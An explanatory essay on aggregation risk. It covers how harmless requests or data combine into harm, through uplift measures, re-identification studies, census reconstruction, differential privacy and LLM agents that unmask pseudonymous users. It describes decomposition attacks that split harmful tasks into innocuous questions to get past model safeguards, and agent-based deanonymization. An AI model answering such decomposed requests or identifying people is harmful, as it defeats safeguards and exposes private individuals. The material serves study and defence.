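# How harmless-looking data requests add up to dangerous capability

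## What it means for harmless requests to add up

Aggregation risk is the risk that pieces of information or help, each harmless alone, enable harm when someone combines them. The idea is older than AI models. Privacy scholars were writing about it by 2008, and the Centre for Humanitarian Data, which helps aid agencies handle data, lists a version of it as the "mosaic effect". The risk now applies to AI models too, because a person can ask a model dozens of small questions in an afternoon, and a safeguard that checks one question at a time may flag none of them.

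Suppose someone asks for five photographs of a person's face from different angles and a twenty-second recording of the same person's voice. Neither request is odd. Portrait painters and game studios work from several angles, and NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors*, an explainer from the US standards institute that tests biometric software, describes how people set up face unlock on their phones by taking pictures of themselves from many sides. Twenty seconds of speech is about the length of a voicemail greeting. Together, though, the photographs and the recording contain much of what friends and machines use to recognise someone. Someone could use the same files to make a talking portrait for a family party, or to make a deepfake (AI-generated audio or video of people saying or doing things they never did) and try to impersonate the person to a relative or a bank.

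Most requests that raise aggregation risk are dual use, so the content of a single request seldom reveals its purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) defines dual-use science as research and technology that people can use for benefit, such as in healthcare, but can also misuse.

### What the combination adds

The legal scholar Daniel Solove treats aggregation as a privacy problem separate from surveillance or disclosure. Combining data can reveal facts that people never expected anyone to learn when they handed over each item. IADC Lexicon's *Data Aggregation*, a definition adapted from a US government security glossary, adds that the combined information is more sensitive than its parts and that whoever combined them was never given permission to see the whole.

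*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition. It calls a privacy harm "compositional" if every step is lawful by itself, the harm would not have happened without each step, and the whole chain carries information out of the setting where the person shared it, with a real effect on that person. In its everyday example, someone tells a friend a secret, the friend mentions it at dinner, and a guest repeats it to that person's employer. The paper contrasts this with cumulative risk, such as two weakly secured systems, where an inspector could find and fix a fault in either system. An inspector who checked each step of a compositional harm would correctly find nothing wrong.

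The photographs fit this definition only loosely, because four might work as well as five, which would make the fifth unnecessary. Aggregation risk is broader, since it also covers collections in which some pieces aren't needed.

### Uplift and the baseline

How much a set of pieces matters depends on the baseline, which is what the person could have done without the help in question, using search engines, books or weaker models. Uplift is how much more likely the person is to complete a harmful task with the help than without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want experimenters to let the unassisted group use web search and ordinary documentation, because the model's contribution would otherwise look too large.

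If 10 of 100 people finish a task with a search engine, and 15 of 100 similar people finish it when they also have an AI model, the difference is five percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio, assisted performance divided by unassisted performance, which here is 1.5. The two measures can rank the same results in opposite orders. A rise from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 has a ratio of 5 but a difference of 0.4 points, while a rise from 40% to 80% has a ratio of only 2 but adds 40 successes per hundred attempts. When nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for a newly possible task.

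*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always show. AI developers still use it in their safety policies. One policy graded in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets its danger threshold at "material uplift" beyond public research and tools, but does not define "material".

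For the photographs, the baseline depends mostly on who is in them. An actor's face and voice are already all over the internet, so five more pictures add almost nothing. They add more for someone who has stayed offline, though the difference may be smaller than that person hopes. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set login rules for US government services, do not count biometric traits as secrets, because strangers can often get them online or with a camera.

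Uplift is also a way to measure aggregation. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of success, and six answers raise it to 30% together but don't change it individually. A reviewer who measures each answer separately would find no uplift from any of them, even though the full set adds 20 percentage points.

### Linking, identifying and verifying

Putting pieces together usually requires linkage, which means knowing that several requests, accounts or records belong to the same person or group. European regulators, whose advice is the subject of Bloomberg Law's *The EU Article 29 Working Party's Opinion on Privacy and Anonymity*, listed linkability as one of three risks that anonymised data has to withstand. The other two are singling out (isolating one individual's records) and inference (deducing an attribute from other values in the data). Someone assembling a profile needs linkage to know that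 two accounts have one owner, and a service needs it to notice that one customer has asked for all the pieces.

Linked records don't have to include a name. Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* quotes Solove describing "high aggregation and low identification", where databases hold a lot of detail about a woman but hardly anyone connects them to her daily life. The reverse is a world of checkpoints where everyone shows papers, but those papers aren't linked to a larger file.

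Identification means finding out who someone is among many. Verification means checking that someone is who they say they are. A phone verifies its owner; a detective who runs a fingerprint through a police database is trying to identify someone. In verification, software compares a new sample with a stored one, computes a similarity score, and accepts the person if the score is above a threshold. Say that 1 stranger in 10,000 would pass. In a search, the chance of a false hit is roughly that rate multiplied by the number of people in the database, according to Biometric Update's *How are biometric systems evaluated*, so a database of 1,000 people already gives about 10%. (The shortcut breaks down for large databases. At 10,000 people the product is 100%, while the true figure, if the comparisons are independent, is about 63%.)

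The false acceptance rate is the share of impostors that a verification system lets through. If two of 1,000 impostors get in, the rate is 0.2%. NIST's *false accept rate (FAR)* entry counts whole login transactions, whereas the related false match rate counts single comparisons. A system can also make false rejections, which turn away genuine users. If 1,000 impostors and 1,000 genuine users try the same system, a strict setting might admit 1 impostor and reject 80 genuine users, while a loose one might admit 90 impostors and reject 3 genuine users. At a setting in between, the system might make 20 errors of each kind. Its equal error rate, the rate at the setting where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, would then be 2%. Researchers like this figure because it summarizes a system's accuracy in one number, but few operators would want to run at that setting. NIST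 requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better and recommends keeping false rejections under 5%, a far looser limit, since a genuine user can try again.

None of these rates covers deliberate copies, because testers measure them with "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own faces. Spoofing is presenting a copy of someone's face, voice or other biometric trait to pass as that person. NIST sets a separate limit for spoofing. Tests should show that fewer than 7% of impostor presentations succeed, which is 700 times the rate it tolerates for zero-effort impostors. The main defence is a liveness check, which tests whether a camera or microphone is receiving a real, present person. NIST requires one for faces and doesn't allow voice comparison at all. It allows a biometric only together with a physical device that the person holds, so a good likeness alone should not open an account.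 The 2025 guidelines also cover fake input that bypasses the camera. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* describes how a certification body has since written criteria for the new rules.

Precision is the share of a system's positive calls that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. If a program tries to name the people behind 1,000 anonymous accounts, offers 200 names and gets 180 right, its precision is 90% and its recall is 18%. Despite the low recall, 180 people have been identified. A misuse monitor tends to have the opposite problem, with high recall but low precision. If 10 of 10,000 users mean harm, and a monitor flags 8 of them and 1% of everyone else, it produces about 108 flags. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 7%.

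### Three patterns of accumulation

Pieces can add up in different ways. In a steady pattern, each piece adds a little capability. In a threshold pattern, the pieces add nothing until there are enough of them. In a front-loaded pattern, the early pieces add most of the capability and later ones add little. The figures below are invented and give someone's chance of success in percent.

| Pieces held | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
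|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Front-loaded | 0 | 30 | 42 | 47 | 49 | 50 |

All three rows end at 50%, but stopping the person at three pieces has very different results. It holds the chance at 30% in the steady case and at zero in the threshold case. In the front-loaded case the chance has already reached 47%, so stopping the person makes little difference.

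Pure threshold cases are rare in ordinary information, but cryptographers build them deliberately. In secret sharing, which Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented independently in 1979, a dealer splits a secret so that too few shares reveal nothing about it. For example, three people might each hold a digit, with the secret being the last digit of the sum. If the digits are 4, 9 and 5, the sum is 18 and the secret is 8. If the dealer chose the digits properly at random, the holders of the 4 and the 9 learn nothing about the secret even by pooling their digits, because each of the ten possible secrets is still equally likely.

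With voice recordings, more of the gain seems to come early, at least in some systems. In tests for *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026), synthetic voices grew more similar to the original as the sample lengthened to about 4 seconds, but barely improved after that. *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026) reports similarity ratings of 3.87, 3.94, 4.02 and 4.03 for samples of 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. The ratings level off at around 6 to 8 seconds, though the gains are small next to the margins of error of about 0.1.

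A third system benefited more from longer recordings. *RSE-TTS* (2026) tested 30 speakers with 3, 6, 12 and 24 seconds of speech and reported average similarity scores, on its own scale, of 0.378, 0.448, 0.518 and 0.569. All 30 voices scored higher at 24 seconds than at 3. The short samples had some help, because in every condition the system also had a fixed summary of each voice computed from the full 24 seconds. The gain per extra second still shrank, from about 0.023 at the start to 0.004 at the end. Even so, a ten-second cap on recordings would limit this system somewhat, while barely affecting the other two.

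The pattern also depends on the measure. Similarity may increase smoothly while a verification system, which accepts only scores above a threshold, switches from rejecting to accepting over a small part of that increase. The pattern therefore has to be tested for each kind of data and each kind of use. Three results on synthetic voices do not establish it for photographs, and they tell us even less about answers to questions.

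### Where the pieces come from

Data about a person is the oldest case. The pieces already exist in photographs, posts and records. The person they describe bears the harm and usually has no say in who combines them. The photographs and the recording are examples of this case.

When the requests go to an AI model, the pieces are the explanations and bits of work it produces, and the victim may be someone no question mentions. A decomposition attack divides a harmful task into questions that each look harmless and combines the answers. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* is an attempt to measure such attacks, using tasks that leading models consistently refuse and that weaker, freely downloadable models cannot do. The second condition matters because if a weaker model could do the whole task, dividing it up for a stronger one would add little.

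Linkage fails when requests go to several services or come from several people. Each service sees only its own part, and *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* finds that people can misuse models in combination even when each is safe by itself. Harmless requests can also add up to harm without an adversary. KC and colleagues imagine a cancer survivor whom national law allows to keep an old diagnosis from insurers. The survivor talks to a chatbot about fear of the cancer returning, with its memory feature on, and later asks it for help with an insurance form. The draft doesn't mention cancer, but it mentions regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. The insurer's software then rates the applicant as a higher risk, though the insurer never saw the conversation and the rating never reaches the chatbot company.

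## How the information in separate answers adds up

Information about a person is the easiest kind to measure, because each fact rules out some of the people it might describe. A fact that halves the number of candidates gives one bit of information, one that leaves a quarter of them gives two, and in general a fact that is true of a share p of the population gives −log₂(p) bits. EFF, a US digital rights group, uses the example of living in Moscow. In 2007 that fact narrowed 6.6 billion people to about 10.5 million, so it gave 9.3 bits.

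Singling out one person from the roughly 340 million in the United States takes log₂(340,000,000), or about 28.3, bits of information. Halving 340 million 28 times leaves about 1.3 people.

### Sex, birth date and postal code

Sex provides 1 bit of information. A birth date provides about 15, since 365 days and some 80 years of age make about 29,000 possible dates. The country has around 33,000 postal code areas (ZIP codes), which provide another 15 bits. The total is about 31 bits, more than the 28.3 needed to single out one person among 340 million. There are about 1.9 billion possible combinations of sex, birth date and ZIP code, so most combinations are empty and most people share theirs with no one. If people were spread evenly across the combinations, about 84% would have a unique one.

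Some ZIP codes hold far more people than others. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* accounts for this, which lowers the information in a ZIP code to 13.8 bits and the total to 29.7. By the same rough calculation, about 68% of people then have a combination of answers that no one else shares.

The best-known estimate is higher. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, used 1990 census figures and concluded that the three facts probably single out 87% of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million. These three facts also appeared in hospital records collected by many US states, which listed a patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex but no name. Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars, and it had the same facts next to names and addresses. Anyone who is unique on those facts in both files can be matched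 by name to their hospital record.

Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated Sweeney's calculation and got 63% for the 2000 census and 61% for 1990. Golle didn't have enough detail about Sweeney's method to explain the gap, but suspected that the 1990 figures for ZIP codes were too coarse. Sweeney's counting rule probably contributed too. It treats everyone in an age group as unique if the group is no larger than the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. For ages 19 to 24 there are 4,380 combinations, so a ZIP code with 4,380 people of that age would count as 4,380 unique people. If birthdays were random, only about 37% of them would have a combination that nobody else in the group shared. The rule also counts nobody as unique in a group slightly over the limit, but on balance it seems to overcount. Golle's 63% is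 the safer figure because it accounts for how many people would share each birthday by chance.

Golle's results also show that the share of unique people follows something close to a threshold pattern, even though the bits accumulate steadily. With sex, ZIP code and year of birth, only 0.2% of people are unique. Adding the month, worth 3.6 bits, raises that to 4.2%. Adding the day, worth another 4.9 bits, raises it to 63.3%. Golle found that the typical person under 50 shares a sex, ZIP code and birth year with a group of about 200. Adding the month cuts that group to about 17, and adding the day usually leaves only that person.

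People who aren't unique may still share their details with only a few others. When Golle replaced the ZIP code with the much larger county, the combination of county, full birth date and sex singled out only 14.8% of people, but 43.6% were in groups of five or fewer. Putting a name to a unique record takes a second source, like the voter list. That source no longer has to be a structured table. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) match people from free text.

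### Why correlated facts add less

Bits add up in full only when the facts are independent. A star sign gives 3.58 bits by itself but adds nothing if you already know the person's birthday. Facts that partly overlap add less than their full amount. EFF calculates that if you know someone was born in December, learning that the person is a Capricorn adds 1.63 bits, because 10 of December's 31 days fall under that sign.

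Sweeney's census figures contain a larger example. About 9% of Americans in 1990 were aged 19 to 24, so learning that someone was in that age group gave about 3.5 bits of information. But in one New York ZIP code, the home of a state university, 4,666 of the 5,418 residents were in that age group. For someone who already knew the ZIP code, the age group added only about 0.2 bits. In Golle's example, a man who falsely claims to be a 21-year-old from Camp Pendleton, a Marine base in California, would match 4,099 others.

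This discount is an average, and it can reverse for people who are unusual where they live. Nationally, learning that someone is under 65 provides only about 0.2 bits, since most people are. But in a Chicago ZIP code that consisted mainly of a retirement community, Sweeney found fewer than 12 residents under 65, so the same fact almost identified them. A data holder who adds up average bits can therefore overestimate the risk to most people and badly underestimate it for a few.

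### Four points of place and time

Movements identify people faster than demographics do. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied fifteen months of phone records for one and a half million people, with each person's location recorded to the nearest antenna and hour. According to the abstract reprinted in OODA Loop's *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), four points of place and time were enough to single out 95% of them. Singling out one person in 1.5 million takes 20.5 bits, so each point needs to contribute only a little over 5 bits, enough to narrow the candidates to about one in 35. Being near a particular antenna at a particular hour easily narrows them that far, even though one person's points are correlated because most people keep returning to the same few places.

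Blurring the records did surprisingly little to make people harder to single out. The study found that uniqueness falls roughly as the 1/10 power of the resolution, so making the data ten times coarser would reduce the share of unique people by only about a fifth.

The 95% figure applies to one dataset. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that four points singled out nearly 75% of people in phone records from Shenzhen, and that the share levelled off near 80% as more points were added. De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues found in *Unique in the shopping mall* that four points singled out 90% of 1.1 million people in three months of credit card records, and that knowing the price of a purchase further raised the risk of re-identification.

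People are harder to single out in larger datasets, but the risk falls slowly as the dataset grows. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* estimates that four points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. The paper's guaranteed minimum is 22%, which is still over four times the 5% re-identification risk that the Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts.

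### When a database gives only totals

Publishing only statistics instead of individual records can still reveal information about individuals, because totals can be combined too. Suppose a company publishes each department's monthly payroll. A department has nine people in March, and in April it has the same nine, on the same pay, plus a newcomer. Subtracting the March total from the April total gives the newcomer's salary. A rule against publishing totals for fewer than five people would allow both totals, because the rule applies to each one separately.

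More generally, every exact total is an equation whose unknowns are the individual records, and enough equations may leave only one solution. Rounding or blurring the totals makes the records harder to work out. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved how much blurring a database would need to protect them.

They considered a database of n people, each with a secret yes or no. It answers only counting questions, such as how many people over 40 have a "yes", and every answer contains some error. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, explain the two main results. In the first, the asker can pose every possible counting question, and each answer is off by less than 5% of n. The asker can then recover at least 80% of the secrets. (Tossing a coin for each person would get about half right.)

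The proof works by elimination. If a guess at everyone's secret is wrong for more than 20% of people, it is wrong in the same direction, "yes" for "no" or "no" for "yes", for more than 10% of all people. One of the questions asks for the count in that group. The guessed count and the true count differ by more than 10% of n, so no answer can be within 5% of n of both. The database's answer is that close to the true count, so the asker can rule out the guess. Any guess that survives every question is right for at least 80% of people.

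The first result needs 2ⁿ questions, which for 100 people is more than a million trillion trillion. The second is more worrying in practice because it needs only about as many random questions as there are people, and an ordinary computer can do the arithmetic. It works as long as the errors are well below the square root of n. In a database of 10,000 people, that means errors well below 100, or 1% of the total. Many published statistics are far more accurate than that.

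Stopping reconstruction isn't enough to protect everyone, either. Cohen and colleagues describe a database that answers from a random half of its records. Nobody could reconstruct 75% of the secrets, because the database doesn't use half of them, but its answers might still expose everyone in the other half.

### What the Census Bureau found in its own tables

The US Census Bureau tested this on its 2010 census, from which it had published more than 150 billion statistics in 180 sets of tables. The Bureau had released only a 10% sample of individual records and named no area in them with fewer than 100,000 people. It considered tables safer, so it published them for single census blocks, some of which had one resident.

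*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) used 34 of the table sets to rebuild records of each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. This is trivial for a block with one resident, because one table gives the person's race, another their age group and sex, and a third their ethnicity. Larger blocks need software that searches for a set of records consistent with every table. The 34 sets contain about 5 billion independent statistics for 309 million people, or about 16 per person.

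The team also calculated how far any two consistent solutions could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one solution existed (with age in 38 groups, some several years wide). An outsider could confirm this without seeing any confidential data. An earlier version of the test left out two of the 34 sets of tables, which count people and adults by race. Including them made the records of 14.3 million more people certain.

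Critics disputed what this meant. Responding to an earlier version of the results, Muralidhar (2022) argued in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each giving people different identities. The uniqueness calculation rules this out for the 97 million but not for everyone else. Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024) object that a rebuilt record has no name on it, so reconstruction does not necessarily lead to identification. The Bureau had swapped some households between areas before making the tables, so even a perfectly rebuilt record may not match what the person at that address answered.

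Ruggles and Van Riper make another criticism in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*. Neighbours tend to resemble one another, so someone who assigned everybody the most common race and ethnicity on their block would be right 77.8% of the time. A high overall success rate therefore proves little. Abowd and colleagues answer this well by looking separately at people who differ from the most common group on their block, for whom such guesses are always wrong. In the perfectly rebuilt blocks, an attacker who already had such a person's name, address, sex and age could infer their race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy. That applies to 3.4 million people, about 1% of the population. This is far fewer than 97 million, but it is better evidence of harm because the tables really did reveal something about these people.

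### Differential privacy as a running account

Differential privacy is a way to limit what answers reveal and to add up the privacy lost across them. It requires randomness in the answers. A method is differentially private with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for any two databases that differ only in one person's record, the probability of any given output from one is at most e^ε times its probability from the other. When ε is small, each output is almost equally likely whatever that person's record contains.

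At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.105. Someone who thought a neighbour had a 50% chance of having a disease could raise that estimate to at most 52.5% after seeing the answer, a shift of at most 0.14 bits. A standard way to enforce this limit for a count is to add random noise with an average size of 1/ε, here 10 people. The noise hardly matters for a count of 50,000, but it makes a count of 4 useless.

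The method is useful for aggregation because the total loss has a known upper limit. Over k answers, the losses add up to at most k × ε, even if the asker chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. For a hundred answers at ε = 0.1, the total loss is at most 10.

That simple sum assumes that every answer points the asker in the same direction by the largest possible amount. Usually some answers mislead a little and partly cancel the others, as steps in random directions do. The advanced composition theorem uses this. It gives a tighter limit for the total, in exchange for a small allowance δ (delta), which is roughly the probability that the limit fails:

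ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

With k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the first term is about 4.8 and the second about 1.05, for a total of about 5.9. The first term covers the random part of the loss, which grows with the square root of the number of answers. The second covers a small average loss per answer, which doesn't cancel out.

| Answers at ε = 0.1 | Simple addition | Advanced bound (δ = 0.00001) |
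|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25.7 |

For a few answers, simple addition gives the better limit. The advanced bound overtakes it at 29 answers with these settings.

For 100 answers, a total loss of 10 would allow someone to go from 50% to 99.995% certainty, and a total of 5.9 would still allow 99.7%. These are worst-case limits, and askers usually learn much less. But an organisation that wants a strong guarantee for 100 answers has to make each one noisier. To keep the simple total at 1, it would need ε = 0.01 per answer, which would raise the average error in a count from 10 people to 100.

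The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. Abowd and colleagues, most of whom worked for the Bureau at some point, found that it defeated their attack and kept the figures accurate enough for drawing voting districts, while each alternative they tried either failed to stop the attack or made the figures too inaccurate. The Bureau may not be able to use it again, because an order bans it from using statistical noise to protect privacy, as Wang (2026) reports in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warns that the restrictions could reduce what the Bureau publishes, and officials have conceded that the ban will prevent some publication, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization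 and Data Loss*. This follows from Dinur and Nissim's result, because an agency that can't make its answers less accurate can protect privacy mainly by giving fewer of them.

### When a refusal is an answer

A database could also give exact answers but refuse any question whose answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal a secret. In 2005 Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim showed that the refusal itself can leak information.

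Suppose a database has revealed that the highest salary among Ana, Ben and Carl is $90,000. Someone then asks for the highest salary among Ana and Ben. If one of them earns $90,000, the database can repeat that figure without revealing which one it is. If neither does, the true answer is lower, and giving it would reveal that Carl earns $90,000. The database therefore refuses to answer in that case, but anyone who knows that it refuses only when the true answer would reveal someone's salary can work out Carl's salary from the refusal.

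The database went wrong by looking at the true answer before deciding whether to give it. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed that it should decide using only the question and what it has already told the asker. The asker could then predict any refusal and would learn nothing from it. But the database would have to refuse more often. In the example, it would have to refuse the second question even when Ana earns $90,000 and the answer would be harmless.

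A differentially private database that stops after 100 answers avoids this leak, because the stopping point doesn't depend on anyone's data.

### What the accounting needs

Adding up how much information leaks requires defining what must stay secret. In differential privacy, the secret is the content of one person's record. The guarantee doesn't cover facts about groups, so a study could still show that smokers get more lung disease, and an insurer could then charge a smoker more whether or not that smoker took part. Leakage from a language model's answers is harder to add up because the secret may be a dangerous skill that no single record contains.

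The number of answers also has to be known, or at least limited. A statistical agency can list its tables in advance and divide a total privacy loss among them. A service with no set limit on questions eventually has to stop answering, add more and more noise to its answers, or let the total loss rise.

Finally, one party has to track the total. If two hospitals hold the same patient's data and each allows a loss of 1, the patient's total can reach 2, though each hospital's own account shows only 1. In practice, often nobody is in a position to add up the total. The Centre for Humanitarian Data runs an exchange that hosted almost 20,000 public datasets in 2020. Its staff assessed the disclosure risk of individual datasets but not of several together. When a researcher there compared over 400 datasets from one crisis, 377 had at least one column heading in common with another. Someone would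 need a shared heading to start linking the files, but having one does not mean that anyone can identify the people in the data.

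## Identifying a person from scattered traces

Sweeney could match hospital records to a voter list because both files had columns for ZIP code, birth date and sex. In forum posts, which have no such columns, someone might mention an old employer in 2017, a child's allergy in 2020 and a local bus route last month. Until recently, connecting those remarks to each other and, harder still, to a name took a patient human reader. Language models can now do much of that reading.

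### The Netflix study

The best-known attack on a structured table used film ratings. In 2006 Netflix published 100 million ratings by about 480,000 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It removed the names but kept the date of each rating. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) tested how much someone would need to know about a subscriber to find their record. Eight ratings were enough for 99% of records, even if two of them were wrong and the dates were up to two weeks off. Two ratings, with dates accurate to within three days, were enough for 68%. For the other 32%, about 3 of the 19 bits needed to single out a subscriber were missing, which leaves around eight candidates.

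Those figures assume that the attacker already knows some of the ratings. The researchers tried the method on real people by taking the public ratings of a few dozen users of IMDb, a film website, and found two convincing matches. For one of them, the matching Netflix record scored 28 standard deviations above the next-best record, whereas for nearly all the other users the gap was no more than 2. The sample was too small to show how many subscribers were exposed, but one matched person's private Netflix record included political and religious films, from which the researchers guessed at the person's views.

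Narayanan and Shmatikov had to design a scoring method for this kind of table. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the test with AI agents (models that can use tools and work through several steps), which received only general instructions in plain language. Each agent had to find a subscriber among 1,000, using ratings and dates that the team had blurred. With two known films, GPT-5 found 79% of subscribers, compared with 56% to 60% for the original method and 53% for Claude 4.5. With four or more films, all of them found over 90%. The agents mostly matched the specialists' method on tables, without requiring the attacker to be a specialist.

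### Naming the people behind online accounts

Lermen and colleagues tested whether models could do the same with ordinary text. They needed accounts whose owners were known, but unmasking anonymous people would have caused the harm they were studying, so they collected the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model then removed names, links and usernames from the profiles but left workplaces, interests and other details that were each too broad to identify someone.

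Broadly, an agent summarises what an account reveals, searches the web for people who fit, and checks the likeliest ones against the evidence. The authors withheld the agent and its exact prompts to prevent misuse. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people (67% recall) and named the wrong person 25 times (90% precision). Running it cost $1 to $4 per profile, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

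The agent's success depended on what people wrote about. It identified 13 of 25 academics on Reddit, but only 9 of 36 people who posted in a forum on software careers. Many of the forum posters discussed their field in general terms, without mentioning employers or projects.

A second experiment started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each owner's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. At 99% precision, the model-based method found 45.1% of the accounts, or about 445, while an adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1%, or one. The Netflix method was at a disadvantage because it was designed for ratings and here had to use a list of 332 attributes, such as employers and programming languages. Another analysis in the same paper gives the model-based method a recall of 33.0% for a pool of this size, which still puts it well ahead but makes the size of its lead less certain.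 Most of the gain came from checking candidates, since search alone found 4.4% of the accounts.

### Interviews with people who expected anonymity

The Hacker News users had never hidden their identities, so identifying people from text stripped of identifying details is a harder test. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with such details removed. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) linked 6 of 24 interviews with scientists from this set to specific published work. Li also reported that safeguards failed when the job was split into harmless-looking tasks, which makes this both a decomposition attack and a privacy attack.

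Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 of the 125 scientists, choosing those who had talked about their past research, and counted 9 as identified. The agent named two more, but those matches conflicted with the transcripts in some respects. The researchers judged the nine matches themselves, and they caution that nobody can fully verify their count or Li's. The 9 of 33 result is not a rate for scientists in general, because the other 92 had given the agent less to work with.

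In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and got 43 matches (3.4%). They counted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. This removes lucky guesses, though a model can make the same mistake three times.

To know for certain who each interview described, Wen and Li then had a model write 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. The five best set-ups identified 47% to 48% of these people. On average, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. A professor's university, field and publications are all public and together match one person, while a film credit matches everyone in the cast.

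With web search switched off, three models also named 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training. Taking a page off the web may therefore not protect the person it describes from models that have already learned its contents.

### How success grows with the number of traces

Lermen and colleagues measured accumulation most directly with film discussions. They took 9,781 Reddit users who posted in 2024 in both the site's largest film forum and smaller ones. They treated each user's posts in the largest forum and in the smaller ones as separate accounts, then tried to match the accounts using only what the user had written about films.

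| Films mentioned in both places | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |
| All users | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

People with only one film in common face almost no risk, while about half of those with ten or more are exposed. Overall recall is only 8.5% because almost half of the users had just one film in common and only 2.5% had ten or more. The table also implies that more than half of the roughly 830 people matched at 90% precision had fewer than five films in common, since each person in that group ran a small risk but the group was far larger.

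Recall in the Reddit table rises fairly steadily with the number of films. In Ko and colleagues' Netflix test, it rose mostly at the start, with the original method going from 56.0% with two films to 90.5% with four and 98.3% with eight. A Netflix rating comes with an exact score and date, whereas a model has to estimate a Reddit user's score from the tone of a comment, so each film gives less information on Reddit. The Reddit pool was also almost ten times larger. The Reddit table compares different people, while the Netflix test added films for the same people. People with ten films in common probably also write more about each film, so the number of films may not explain the whole rise in the Reddit table.

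Traces can also accumulate as separate chances of a slip. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, studied services that pass a user's questions to a chatbot company without the user's name or network address. They simulated a company trying to match these anonymous conversations to earlier ones from named customers. At a setting that wrongly matched 10% of people who weren't on file, the company could link at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of the known users of coding assistants, and for up to 10% of the known users of a general chatbot. (The first range comes from only about 30 people.)

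A single conversation linked to its author is enough to identify them. If each conversation had an independent 3% chance of revealing who wrote it, the chance that at least one of a person's twenty conversations would do so is 46%.

But a longer customer history sometimes lowered the company's success rate, because it also brought in more customers to confuse with one another.

### Searching in a larger crowd

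Picking the right person gets harder as the number of candidates grows, but only slowly. In the LinkedIn experiment, at 90% precision, recall fell from 68.3% among 1,000 candidates to 63.2% among 10,000 and 55.2% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to these results and those from smaller pools, and on it recall falls by about nine percentage points with every tenfold increase in candidates. Extending the line gives a recall of 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million. Nobody has tested pools that large, and the line may not stay straight.

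A crowd may also not contain the right person. Every search in the fixed-pool experiments above had a correct answer, which makes the attacker's task easier. In a further test, the team estimated that even if only one search in 10,000 had a correct answer, the method would still find 9% of the findable people at 90% precision. That would require no more than about one false match per million searches. The team ran only about 5,000 searches without a correct answer, so even if none of those produced a false match, the true precision could still be below 2%. The estimate for rare matches is therefore much less well supported than the results for large pools.

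### Cheaper, but not cleverer than an investigator

All these recall figures probably overstate the danger to careful people. Users who link their forum account to LinkedIn aren't trying to hide, and they may reveal more in their posts than someone who is. Two halves of one account also resemble each other more than a person's official and secret accounts would. Lermen and colleagues accept both points but argue that precision should drop less than recall for careful users, because an attacker can decline to guess when the evidence is weak.

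A skilled investigator would recognise the same clues as an AI agent, but might need hours to build a profile that the agent finishes in minutes. How much the agent helps therefore depends on who is using it. A police force or a rich company could already identify one chosen person, and with an agent it could try thousands. A jealous former partner with no research skills gets more help with identifying a single person. Most people who post under a pseudonym have relied on nobody thinking it worth hours of work to identify them.

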